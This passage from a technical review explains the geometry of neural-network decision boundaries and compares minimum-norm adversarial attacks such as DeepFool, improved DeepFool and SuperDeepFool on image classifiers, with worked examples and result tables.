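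Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary bowing inward towards the input, which could mean either that it closes in around the input or that it bulges towards it. Their derivation settles the question. They define F as the logit of the correct class minus that of the rival, so F is positive at the input, and for a unit vector v along the surface their curvature is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv/‖∇F‖

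where H is the Hessian of F. For a circular boundary of radius 2 around the input, F = 2 − ‖x‖, and the formula gives +1/2. Positive curvature therefore means that the boundary closes in around the input, and negative curvature means that it bends away, as the parabola does. The limit on the radius of curvature in the previous section fits this reading, since it applies only to a boundary that closes in.

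*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same convention, and Paiton and colleagues say they follow it. In a direction of positive curvature, even moving sideways eventually crosses the boundary.

### Curvature near natural images

Paiton and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially with L2 perturbations of size 0.5. With the usual ReLU, the decision boundary bends only at the joins between flat pieces, and *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) expresses this bending as the angle between neighbouring pieces. Paiton and colleagues instead used ELU, a smoother function with second derivatives, and found that the change had little effect on accuracy.

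For each of 100 test images, one study searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on until it had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. In the normally trained network, the first perturbation was shorter than 0.25 for 98% of the images, and the tenth was shorter than 0.25 for 89%. In the adversarially trained network, the first was shorter than 1 for 60% of the images, and the tenth was shorter than 1 for 19%.

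Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions for every image, which is evidence against flat boundaries. If all ten logits were linear, nine hyperplanes would separate the original class from the other classes. Once a search had found nine directions spanning the hyperplanes' normals, no further perpendicular direction could reach any of the hyperplanes. The search was approximate, so this is not a strict proof, but 50 directions are hard to reconcile with nine flat boundaries.

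They then computed curvatures for 50 of the images, using ten directions for each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The mean curvature was larger in magnitude at boundary points close to an image than at those between two test images. In the normally trained network it tended to be negative near images, so on average the boundary bent away from them. This kind of bending could explain the mismatch on WRN-28-10.

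Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature within smaller subspaces and found it notably larger in those spanned by the short perturbations than in random ones. These directions matter most to an attack because they reach the boundary soonest.

Adversarial training flattened the decision boundary, more so near the images than further away. The effect was clear in the subspaces of short perturbations but weaker in random subspaces, so testing only random directions would miss much of it.

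Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a much larger residual network, WideResNet-70-16, using one normally trained copy and one adversarially trained copy. Its curvature profiles were largely consistent with those of ResNet-50, and the distances to the decision boundary were similar in the two normally trained networks. Boundaries were farther away in the adversarially trained WideResNet than in the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between normal and adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature more than architecture or test accuracy does. However, they measured the larger network's curvature on only 10 images and in eight-dimensional subspaces, and both architectures are residual convolutional networks.

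On MNIST, the trends were mostly the same and the curvatures were generally smaller. However, in the subspaces of short perturbations, the adversarially trained MNIST network had a more curved boundary than the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. How much curvature remains after adversarial training therefore depends on the data.

### Flat on average, curved in a few directions

SuperDeepFool repeatedly approximates the decision boundary with a hyperplane. To justify this, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that the boundaries of state-of-the-art networks have small mean curvature near data. They cite two earlier studies, both of which also found strong curvature in some directions.

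*The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a review by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), shows cross-sections of decision boundaries. Those taken along random directions are almost flat, even over sideways distances many times greater than the distance from the input to the boundary, but others curve sharply. The review also warns that a flat boundary does not make the network's function linear.

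*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of LeNet and Network in Network at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most were close to zero, a few were large, and the negative ones outweighed the positive ones.

A boundary can have low mean curvature and still curve strongly in some directions. Suppose 30 of the 3,071 principal curvatures are −8, the value at the lowest point of the parabola above, and the rest are zero. The mean is −0.078, which corresponds to a radius of about 13, more than a hundred times the distance to the boundary, but the radius in each of the 30 directions is only 0.125. Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel, which brings the mean closer to zero. A cross-section in a random direction has the mean curvature on average,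 so it looks flat.

DeepFool's perturbations lie more in directions where the boundary is strongly curved than random vectors do. From 100 training images, Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 directions in which the boundary curves strongly around many images. These make up about 6.5% of the input dimensions. A random vector's component in this subspace has 0.25 times the vector's length, compared with 0.64 for DeepFool's perturbations in LeNet and 0.60 in Network in Network. Low mean curvature is therefore weak support for treating the boundary as flat along DeepFool's path.

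To test the importance of such directions in another way, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 images to find a small subspace in which LeNet's boundary has strong positive curvature. Random perturbations from this subspace changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the size required for ordinary random noise to have the same effect. The few curved directions have a large effect on the classifier, even though they barely change the average curvature.

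The two groups appear to agree that the boundary tends to bend away from natural images, but the signs in the earlier work are inconsistent. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2018 study, omits the minus sign from the curvature formula. Its method for detecting perturbed images also subtracts the logits in the opposite order, which restores the convention of Paiton and colleagues. By that convention, negative average curvature marks an unperturbed image, as expected, but a table in the same paper reverses the signs.

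Paiton and colleagues also argue that the earlier curvature formulas are wrong because they give incorrect values for spheres. In the test, the formula from Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, always has an average error of 1 divided by the product of the dimension and the radius. A single extra zero in the list of curvatures would produce exactly this error, and one extra zero among 3,072 values would not change the overall result. Other formulas in the comparison use a projection that is correct only if the gradient has length 1. If the code used in those studies contained the same mistake, it could have distorted their results. However, the finding that a few directions are strongly curved does not depend on these studies alone, since Paiton and colleagues found more curvature in selected subspaces with their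 own method.

Poole and colleagues found that the largest principal curvature of the decision boundary can grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. This is consistent with the drop in alignment from LeNet to the deeper residual networks, but it can only suggest an explanation because training changes the boundary so much.

### How fast the gradient changes at the input

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also report "input curvature", their term for the norm of the Hessian at the original image, which is different from the curvature of the boundary. They compared a standard network with two adversarially trained networks. One was trained on perturbations from DDN, which is also a minimum-norm attack, and the other on perturbations from SuperDeepFool.

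| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Hessian norm relative to gradient | Median distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.54 | 600 | 74 | 0.09 |
| With DDN | 0.91 | 2.86 | 4.32 | 0.73 |
| With SuperDeepFool | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 1.01 |

The Hessian norm falls by a factor of about 800 between the first row and the last. Part of this fall is a change of scale, because the gradient also shrinks by a factor of 25. The relative figure, which removes this effect, falls by a factor of about 45.

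Even that overstates how much easier the linear step becomes, because adversarial training also moves the boundary further away. The difficulty of the step depends on how much the gradient can change over the whole distance to the boundary. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough measure of this change, which is about 6.7 for the standard network, 3.2 for the network trained with DDN and 1.7 for the one trained with SuperDeepFool, an improvement of about a factor of four from the first to the last.

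By the Taylor bound in the previous section, the fraction of the original margin that remains after one step is at most half this product, if the step is about as long as the distance and the Hessian norm stays constant along it. For the standard network this limit is 3.3, so the step is not guaranteed to reduce the margin at all. For the network trained with SuperDeepFool it is about 0.8, which guarantees a reduction of only about a fifth. Linearisation should therefore work better on adversarially trained networks, but these figures do not imply that it will be exact.

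### Vision transformers

There is little evidence on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention layers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested one, a ViT-B-16 with 98.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The median perturbation was 0.29 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool. The ratio of 2.9 is the same as on WRN-28-10, so DeepFool overestimates the distance on this transformer by at least a similar factor.

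They report only lengths for the transformer, not alignment or curvature, and the curvature measurements by Paiton and colleagues do not include transformers. The same ratio could come from a different mix of length error and direction error on a transformer, so the results for convolutional networks do not show which correction would help most there.

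## Correcting the length of the perturbation

Length error is easier to correct than direction error, because finding where a perturbation crosses the boundary requires only labels, not gradients. DeepFool doesn't search for this crossing, since Croce and Hein describe its purpose as quickly providing a perturbation of average quality. An attack can search along the whole perturbation or only along the last step. It can also take smaller steps, so the last one overshoots less.

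### A line search from the original input

The usual line search works by bisection. It starts with the multiples 0 and 1 of the perturbation r, where 0 leaves the label unchanged and 1 changes it. It tests the midpoint, uses it to replace whichever end has the same outcome, and repeats. Each test takes one forward pass through the network, and ten tests locate a point where the label changes to within a thousandth of the length of r. Returning the end with the changed label guarantees that the shortened perturbation still changes the label. If the label changes several times along the line, bisection finds one of these points but not necessarily the first.

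A line search does not reduce the direction error. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search to DeepFool and tested it on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and the normally trained WRN-28-10. The last column below gives the smallest perturbation length that any of their attacks reached on each network.

| Network | DeepFool | With line search | Smallest found |
|---|---|---|---|
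| Normally trained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained, A | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Adversarially trained, B | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, C | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search shortened the perturbations by 15% to 19% on all four networks, but the share of the known excess it removed varied more. On network C it removed 0.23 of the 0.32 excess, while on the normally trained network most of the excess remained. For the other minimum-norm attacks in the comparison, a line search made a difference of at most 0.01, except for SuperDeepFool, where the difference reached 0.05. Some of these attacks already end with such a search.

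### A search back along the last step

The point before DeepFool's last step still has the original label, so the last step must cross the boundary. Searching along that step is the same as searching from the original input if DeepFool took only one step, but the results can differ after several. Suppose the boundary is the line y = 1 and DeepFool moves from (0, 0) to (−0.7, 0.9) and then to (−0.7, 1.3). A search along the last step ends at (−0.7, 1), which is 1.22 from the start. A line search from the original input to the final point also shrinks the sideways movement and ends at (−0.54, 1), which is 1.14 from the start.

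*Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025) proposes several changes to the steps, along with a last-step search called postMin. postMin first moves back by half the last step. If the label is still changed, it moves back by another quarter of the step; otherwise, it moves forward by a quarter. The moves keep halving until they are smaller than a preset fraction of the step. With the fraction set to 10⁻¹², there are 39 moves.

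As printed, postMin can return a perturbation that leaves the label unchanged, because it tests the label before each move but not after the last one, and returns the sum of all the moves. Suppose the last step crosses the boundary 0.3 of the way along. The first move leads to 0.5, where the label has changed, and the second to 0.25, where it has not. If the search stopped there, the perturbation it returned would not change the label. More moves bring the end point closer to the crossing, but it can still be on either side. If crossings are spread evenly along the last step, about half of the returned perturbations fail in exact arithmetic.

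The search could avoid this failure by storing the last tested point whose label changed and returning it. Multiplying the final sum by 1.02 would usually work too. Mikołajczyk and colleagues set this overshoot to its usual value, but their listing does not include the multiplication, and they report no fooling rates. The effect on the reported lengths should be small, because a failed search still ends very close to the boundary.

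The 39 moves are also far more than necessary. PyTorch's default 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart for pixel values between 0.5 and 1, so most of the later moves are too small to change the image.

### Changing the size of the steps

Mikołajczyk and colleagues also divide each DeepFool step by a factor γ:

rᵢ = |f′ₗ| w′ₗ/(γ‖w′ₗ‖²)

With γ = 1.3, each step is 77% of its usual length. Numerical analysts call this damping and use it to make Newton's method converge from distant starting points. Here it reduces overshoot. In the ellipse example, two damped steps and the final factor of 1.02 give a perturbation of length 0.358 instead of 0.456.

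Damping helps less when the boundary is flat and the margin function linear, because DeepFool's full step is already exact. With γ = 1.3, 23% of the distance to the boundary remains after one step, 5% after two and 1.2% after three. Multiplying the sum of the three steps by 1.02 then takes the input across. The GitHub code, however, computes each new step from the multiplied point. If γ = 1.3 were added to that code, the input would approach a flat boundary but never cross it without the small constant that the code adds to every step.

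Smaller steps can also reduce direction error, because the attack recomputes the gradient more often, but they do not eliminate it. For the function (y − 1)eˣ, where DeepFool's direction error was about 0.23, infinitely small steps follow a curve from the origin to (−0.5, 1). That point is 1.118 from the origin, so the direction error is still about 0.12.

The other variants are designed for speed. One increases γ at each step, for example γᵢ = 3/4 + i/8, with i starting at 0. The first step is then a third longer than DeepFool's, and later steps become shorter. Another uses momentum, as in network training, and adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. On the function x² − 1, starting at 3, momentum with β = 0.3 crosses the boundary after two steps instead of three, but the perturbation has length 2.31 instead of 2.03.

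The last variant, qAdam, adds a term based on the Adam optimizer, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the first step, these averages equal the gradient and its square, so the added term is plus or minus the learning rate for every pixel value. Its size does not depend on how close the image is to the boundary.

### Results on two networks

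Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested the variants on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used two smaller versions of that dataset: Tiny ImageNet, which has images of 64 × 64 pixels, and Mini-ImageNet, which keeps the original resolution. The table gives the average perturbation length relative to the image, as in the 2015 experiments, and the time per image.

| Network and images | DeepFool | γ = 1.3 | postMin | Both |
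|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 6.01 × 10⁻⁶ (129 ms) | 5.22 × 10⁻⁶ (151 ms) | 4.62 × 10⁻⁶ (339 ms) | 4.25 × 10⁻⁶ (360 ms) |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ (314 ms) | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ (476 ms) | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ (597 ms) | 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ (764 ms) |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 12.8 × 10⁻⁴ (148 ms) | 10.8 × 10⁻⁴ (160 ms) | 8.78 × 10⁻⁴ (260 ms) | 8.02 × 10⁻⁴ (262 ms) |
| VGG-19, Mini-ImageNet | 6.51 × 10⁻⁴ (712 ms) | 5.76 × 10⁻⁴ (816 ms) | 5.25 × 10⁻⁴ (1290 ms) | 4.89 × 10⁻⁴ (1331 ms) |

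Both corrections shortened the average perturbation in every row. With postMin, the average fell by 31% and 19% on VGG-19 and by 23% for ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, but by only 2% for ResNet-50 on Mini-ImageNet. The median sometimes fell much more than the mean. For VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet, postMin reduced the median from 7.51 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.09 × 10⁻⁴, which suggests that DeepFool often overshoots this network's boundary by a wide margin.

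When postMin is run after both versions, γ = 1.3 still gives perturbations 6% to 9% shorter than full steps do. Since postMin removes the last step's overshoot from both, the remaining gain probably comes mostly from a better direction.

For ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, postMin adds 210 ms, or about 5 ms per move. One ordinary DeepFool step, with its ten gradients, takes about 69 ms. Ten moves would therefore take less time than one more DeepFool step and locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the last step.

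The faster variants gave longer perturbations on the same network and images:

| Variant | Mean steps | Time | Mean relative size | With postMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.87 | 129 ms | 6.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.62 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Momentum, β = 0.1 | 1.84 | 130 ms | 6.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Momentum, β = 0.3 | 1.76 | 121 ms | 6.79 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| γᵢ = 3/4 + i/8 | 1.94 | 136 ms | 7.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.04 × 10⁻⁶ |
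| γᵢ = 1/2 + i/8 | 1.63 | 121 ms | 9.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.21 × 10⁻⁶ |
| qAdam | 1.35 | 101 ms | 28.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

DeepFool usually needs only one or two steps, so faster variants can save little time. qAdam saved 28 ms but made the average perturbation almost five times as long. Even after postMin, the average perturbation was more than twice as long as with ordinary steps, because a search along the last step cannot correct a poor direction. None of these faster variants is an improvement for measuring robustness.

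### The constant added to each step

Some of the gain for ResNet-50 may be unrelated to linearisation. Mikołajczyk and colleagues report that the official DeepFool code adds 10⁻⁴ to |f′ₗ| for numerical stability, and that this may make some steps too long. The GitHub code and DISTIL, a library for choosing which training data to label, add the constant to the length of the step instead. CleverHans adds 10⁻⁵ to the difference in logits. Unlike a constant added to the length, which has the same effect everywhere, one added to the logits has an effect that depends on the gradient.

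An extra 10⁻⁴ is negligible for a step of length 0.1, but the ResNet-50 perturbations on Tiny ImageNet are much shorter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ImageNet averages that Mikołajczyk and colleagues list imply a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.5. An image with 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values then has a length of about 56, and a relative perturbation of 6.01 × 10⁻⁶ has a length of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. At 1.87 steps per image, the extra 10⁻⁴ per step would contribute about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, more than half of the total.

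The constant would matter much less on Mini-ImageNet. A photograph of 500 × 375 pixels has a length of about 380, and the average ResNet-50 perturbation is therefore about 4 × 10⁻³ long, so the constant would account for only 4% or 5% of it. This could explain why the gain from postMin fell from 23% to 2%. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest instead that larger perturbations may leave relatively less room for improvement. But postMin considerably shortened VGG-19's perturbations on both datasets, and these are far larger than ResNet-50's. Mikołajczyk and colleagues do not state whether their code kept the constant, but it would make up only about 0.2% of VGG-19's perturbations on Tiny ImageNet, so the VGG-19 results are better evidence that the corrections reduce linearisation error.

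### Unusually short distances for ResNet-50

The ResNet-50 values are surprisingly small. VGG-19's values are of a similar order to those that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on ImageNet networks in 2015, but ResNet-50's value on Tiny ImageNet is about 200 times smaller than VGG-19's. A perturbation that small, spread over the image, changes a typical pixel by less than a thousandth of the step between brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image file, so saving the perturbed image in such a file would erase the change.

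A misplaced exponent is unlikely, because the qAdam results fit the same scale. With the ResNet-50 learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the term that qAdam adds at the first step has a relative size of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ at any resolution. The reported medians for qAdam are similar, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ on Tiny ImageNet and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ on Mini-ImageNet.

Because DeepFool divides the margin by the length of its gradient, such short distances mean that the two highest logits were nearly tied, the gradient was extremely steep, or both. Mikołajczyk and colleagues ran their main tests on raw images, without the standardisation normally applied before these networks. Omitting it could have disturbed the logits, but standardising the Tiny ImageNet images only raised the average to 8.22 × 10⁻⁶. Mikołajczyk and colleagues report neither logits nor the networks' accuracy on these datasets, so the cause remains unknown and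 the ResNet-50 values are not a reliable guide to that network's robustness.

### No comparison with stronger attacks

Mikołajczyk and colleagues cite SuperDeepFool but compare their variants only with the original DeepFool. Their results show that γ = 1.3 and postMin tighten DeepFool's upper bound on the distance, but not how much excess remains. Estimating the excess requires a comparison with a pool of other attacks, as in the evaluation by Scionis and colleagues. The two networks that Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested are also old designs, and neither had adversarial training.

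Even after the line search, DeepFool's perturbations could be much longer than necessary. On a normally trained ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median length of 0.31 for DeepFool and 0.10 or less for four other attacks. Shortening DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%, as the line search did on CIFAR-10, would still leave a median of about 0.26.

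## Correcting the direction with SuperDeepFool

A line search shortens a perturbation but cannot turn it. SuperDeepFool turns it by adding a projection after DeepFool's steps. Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *Revisiting DeepFool*, introduced the attack, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues presented a revised version under its present name at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. (The two versions spell the first author's name differently.)

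### Deriving the projection

The minimal perturbation ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it there, so it is parallel to the gradient at its own end point. Let x be the point an attack has reached and w the gradient of the margin function at x. The perturbation x − x₀ has one part along w and one part perpendicular to w. The projection keeps the first part and discards the second, which moves the end point to

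x₀ + ((x − x₀)ᵀw/‖w‖²) w

If the boundary is flat and x lies on it, the same formula gives the minimal perturbation in a single projection. The hyperplane through x with normal w contains every point z for which w·(z − x) = 0. The shortest path from x₀ to this hyperplane runs along w, so the nearest point has the form x₀ + tw. Substituting this for z gives t = w·(x − x₀)/‖w‖², which is the factor in the formula.

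The projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle between x − x₀ and w. The scale of w cancels, so with two classes the projection from a given point is the same for logits and probabilities, unlike DeepFool's step. With more classes, the two projections match only if the point is on the decision boundary.

The hyperplane passes through x, so if x lies beyond the boundary, the hyperplane does too at that point. The projection then corrects the direction but does not remove the overshoot.

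### Alternating steps and projections

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues define a family of attacks, SDF(m,n), which take m DeepFool steps, then n projections, and repeat the cycle until the label changes. Their preferred version, SDF(∞,1), which they call SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes and then applies one projection. For several classes, with a again the original label, it works as follows.

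1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the label changes. Call the end point x̃ and its label k.
2. Compute w = ∇fₖ(x̃) − ∇fₐ(x̃), the gradient of the margin function between the two classes.
3. Move to x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)ᵀw/‖w‖²) w.
4. If the network still gives this point the label a, go back to line 1. Otherwise return the difference between this point and x₀.

The projection in line 3 measures from the original input x₀, so it can undo sideways movement from earlier steps. It uses the boundary of whichever class DeepFool reached, so it does not show whether another class was nearer.

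### Direction and length in the ellipse example

DeepFool's step in the ellipse example went from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9), a perturbation of (0.2, 0.4). The gradient at the end point is (0.6, 1.8), so

(x − x₀)ᵀw/‖w‖² = (0.12 + 0.72)/(0.36 + 3.24) = 0.2333

and the projected perturbation is 0.2333 × (0.6, 1.8) = (0.14, 0.42). Its length is 0.443, barely less than the 0.447 it had before. The new end point is (1.14, 0.92), where f is 0.171, so it is still past the boundary and the algorithm stops.

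The projection improves the direction far more than the length. DeepFool's perturbation was about 8 degrees from the minimal one, and the projected perturbation is within a tenth of a degree of it. The projected perturbation is still longer than necessary, because a line search along it crosses the boundary at 0.790 of its length.

| Correction | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.200, 0.900) | 0.447 |
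| Line search only | (1.158, 0.815) | 0.353 |
| Projection only | (1.140, 0.920) | 0.443 |
| Projection, then line search | (1.111, 0.832) | 0.350 |

The last row equals the true minimum to three decimals. The line search removes the length error and the projection removes the direction error, so neither correction replaces the other.

The projection matters more when DeepFool has moved sideways. For the function (y − 1)eˣ, DeepFool ended at (−0.724, 1.019) after the multiplication by 1.02, with a length of 1.25. The gradient there is parallel to (0.019, 1), so the projection gives (0.019, 1.005) and reduces the length to 1.005, compared with a true distance of 1.

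When the boundary bends away from the input, the projection usually stops short and DeepFool has to run again. For example, on the parabola y = 0.09 + 4x² from the section on trained networks, with the margin function y − 0.09 − 4x², DeepFool might reach the boundary at (0.1, 0.13). The projection moves this point to (−0.024, 0.030), which still has the original label. Two DeepFool steps then reach (−0.013, 0.091), on the boundary to within rounding. The perturbation's length has fallen from 0.164 to 0.092, compared with a true distance of 0.09.

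### Whether the method includes a line search

The published algorithm listings for SuperDeepFool contain no line search, but Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues state in an appendix that they add one to the end of their algorithms. The median perturbation length in the main comparison is 0.09 on WRN-28-10, which matches the appendix's result with a line search (0.09) rather than without one (0.10). An implementation that follows only the listings would therefore tend to return longer perturbations than the paper reports.

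The difference is small, but it is about as large as SuperDeepFool's lead over its competitors. The table uses the same four CIFAR-10 networks as the line-search test of DeepFool. The last column gives the shortest result from four other minimum-norm attacks: DDN, ALMA, FMN and Croce and Hein's FAB.

| Network | SuperDeepFool, no line search | With line search | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
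| Normally trained | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Adversarially trained, A | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Adversarially trained, B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Adversarially trained, C | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

With the line search, SuperDeepFool finds perturbations as short as or shorter than those of the other attacks on three networks. Without it, SuperDeepFool does not lead on any of them, and all four other attacks find shorter perturbations on network C.

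### What the proofs cover

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues prove that repeated projections either make the perturbation parallel to the gradient or shrink it to zero, which they call the trivial solution. This result concerns the perturbation's direction, while the convergence result for DeepFool concerns reaching the boundary.

To prove this, let θᵢ be the angle between the perturbation rᵢ and the line of the gradient at its end point. Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by cos θᵢ, so the length after many projections is the starting length times the product of these cosines. If the angles do not tend to zero, infinitely many of the cosines stay below some number smaller than 1, and the length goes to zero. Otherwise, the perturbation lines up with the gradient.

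SuperDeepFool is unlikely to reach the trivial solution, a perturbation of zero length. As a perturbation shrinks towards zero, the gradients at successive end points become nearly equal. If the gradient is not zero at x₀ and changes smoothly around it, the cosines then approach 1 so quickly that their product stays positive. The length can therefore reach zero only if some perturbation is exactly perpendicular to the gradient. An exact right angle is unlikely in practice, but it would send SuperDeepFool back to x₀, where DeepFool would repeat the same path endlessly.

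A bigger gap is that the result does not involve the boundary. In the ellipse example, the direction is right, but the length stays close to 0.443 and f stays at about 0.17 no matter how many times the projection is repeated, so the point never returns to the boundary.

SuperDeepFool alternates two operations, and neither result covers the alternation. A figure caption in the 2023 version asserts without proof that the attack eventually converges to the nearest boundary point. The 2024 version lists the lack of a local guarantee as a limitation.

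The assertion does not hold for every smooth boundary. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance d, and the boundary bends away from the input with curvature c, so that it follows y = d + cx²/2. At a small sideways offset x, the normal is parallel to (−cx, 1), and the projection lands at an offset of about −cdx. Each round therefore multiplies the offset by roughly −cd, so the offset grows if cd > 1. For the parabola above, cd = 8 × 0.09 = 0.72, so the offset shrinks.

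If the curvature is 20 instead of 8, cd is 1.8 and a small offset grows. With the margin function y − 0.09 − 10x² and a first boundary point at (0.02, 0.094), the attack ends up alternating between two points about 0.02 to either side of the nearest one, each about 6% too far from the input. Every projected point keeps the original label, so the loop as printed never ends. A limit on the number of rounds would stop it with little harm here, but the example shows that convergence needs a condition on curvature. The limit on the radius of curvature at the nearest point applies only to a boundary that curves around the input, so it does not help here.

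There is also no proof that SDF(∞,1) is the best member of the family. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues chose it because it did best in their tests, and they can only speculate about why it did. They interpret each round as replacing the boundary with a hyperplane and solving the resulting linear problem exactly. The boundary's low mean curvature supports this interpretation only weakly, but the interpretation suggests why a projection should wait until DeepFool has reached the boundary. Before then, the gradient is normal to a surface where the margin is not zero, and its direction may differ from the boundary's normal.

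### Comparing members of the family

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues compared four members of the SuperDeepFool family with DeepFool on CIFAR-10. The perturbation lengths and gradient counts below are for a small convolutional network. The cosines are for three other networks and show how closely the perturbation aligns with the gradient at the perturbed image.

| Attack | Mean length | Median length | Gradients | Cosine, LeNet | Cosine, ResNet-18 | Cosine, WRN-28-10 |
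|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.17 | 0.15 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SDF(1,1) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SDF(1,3) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 26 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SDF(3,1) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| SDF(∞,1) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Any projection greatly improves alignment on the two larger networks. Extra DeepFool steps before the projection help further, but extra projections do not. SDF(1,3) uses more gradients than SDF(1,1) and does worse on every measure. This is likely because the first projection often moves the point off the boundary, so the second and third use gradients computed away from the boundary.

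Compared with DeepFool, SDF(∞,1) shortens the median perturbation by a third and needs a little over twice as many gradients. Its cosines of 0.72 and 0.80 on the larger networks correspond to angles of 44 and 37 degrees. Measuring beyond the boundary may account for part of these angles, but direction error may also contribute.

### Comparing with other minimum-norm attacks

The next table gives median perturbation lengths, with the number of gradient computations in brackets where available. C&W is an older and much slower attack by Carlini and Wagner. All three networks are large residual networks, and the first two were trained normally.

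| Attack | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| C&W | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
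| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

On the normally trained ResNet-50, SuperDeepFool uses 14 more gradients than DeepFool and reduces the median from 0.31 to 0.09, a factor of 3.4. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 the factor is 1.7, as expected if adversarial training makes the boundary flatter and leaves less for the projection to correct.

SuperDeepFool's perturbations are only 0.01 shorter than those of the best other attack on all three networks. Its advantage in computation is clearer, since it used between a quarter and a half as many gradients as the competitor that used the fewest. Its lead in length was somewhat larger on an adversarially trained 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, where its median was 0.65 with 46 gradients, compared with 0.68 with 100 gradients for ALMA.

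SuperDeepFool did not find the smallest perturbations on every network. On an MNIST network trained to make its robustness verifiable, Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues measured a median perturbation size of 1.26 for ALMA and 1.37 for SuperDeepFool. Both attacks changed the label of every image, but ALMA needed 1,000 gradients and SuperDeepFool needed 52. When the researchers limited ALMA to 100 gradients, its median rose to 4.96.

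Some other medians in this test are hard to compare because the attacks failed on some images. FMN reached a median of 1.34 with 1,000 gradients but fooled the network on only 89% of the images. With more gradients, DDN's median rose from 1.46 to 1.97 and its fooling rate rose from 94% to 99%. This is probably because the medians leave out failures, so an attack that also succeeds on difficult images looks worse.

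### A design change that DeepFool misjudges

An inaccurate attack does the most harm when its error differs between the networks being compared. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues found such a case when they trained ResNet-18 and MobileNet, a small convolutional network, with and without pooling layers. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the previous layer's output.

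| Attack | ResNet-18, no pooling | ResNet-18, max-pooling | MobileNet, no pooling | MobileNet, max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| DDN | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ALMA | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Max-pooling more than doubles the robustness of ResNet-18 when measured with DeepFool, but adds 31% when measured with SuperDeepFool. Pooling increases measured robustness under every attack, but most of the gain measured with DeepFool is error, because its perturbations are 2.5 times as long as the shortest known ones without pooling and 4.3 times as long with it.

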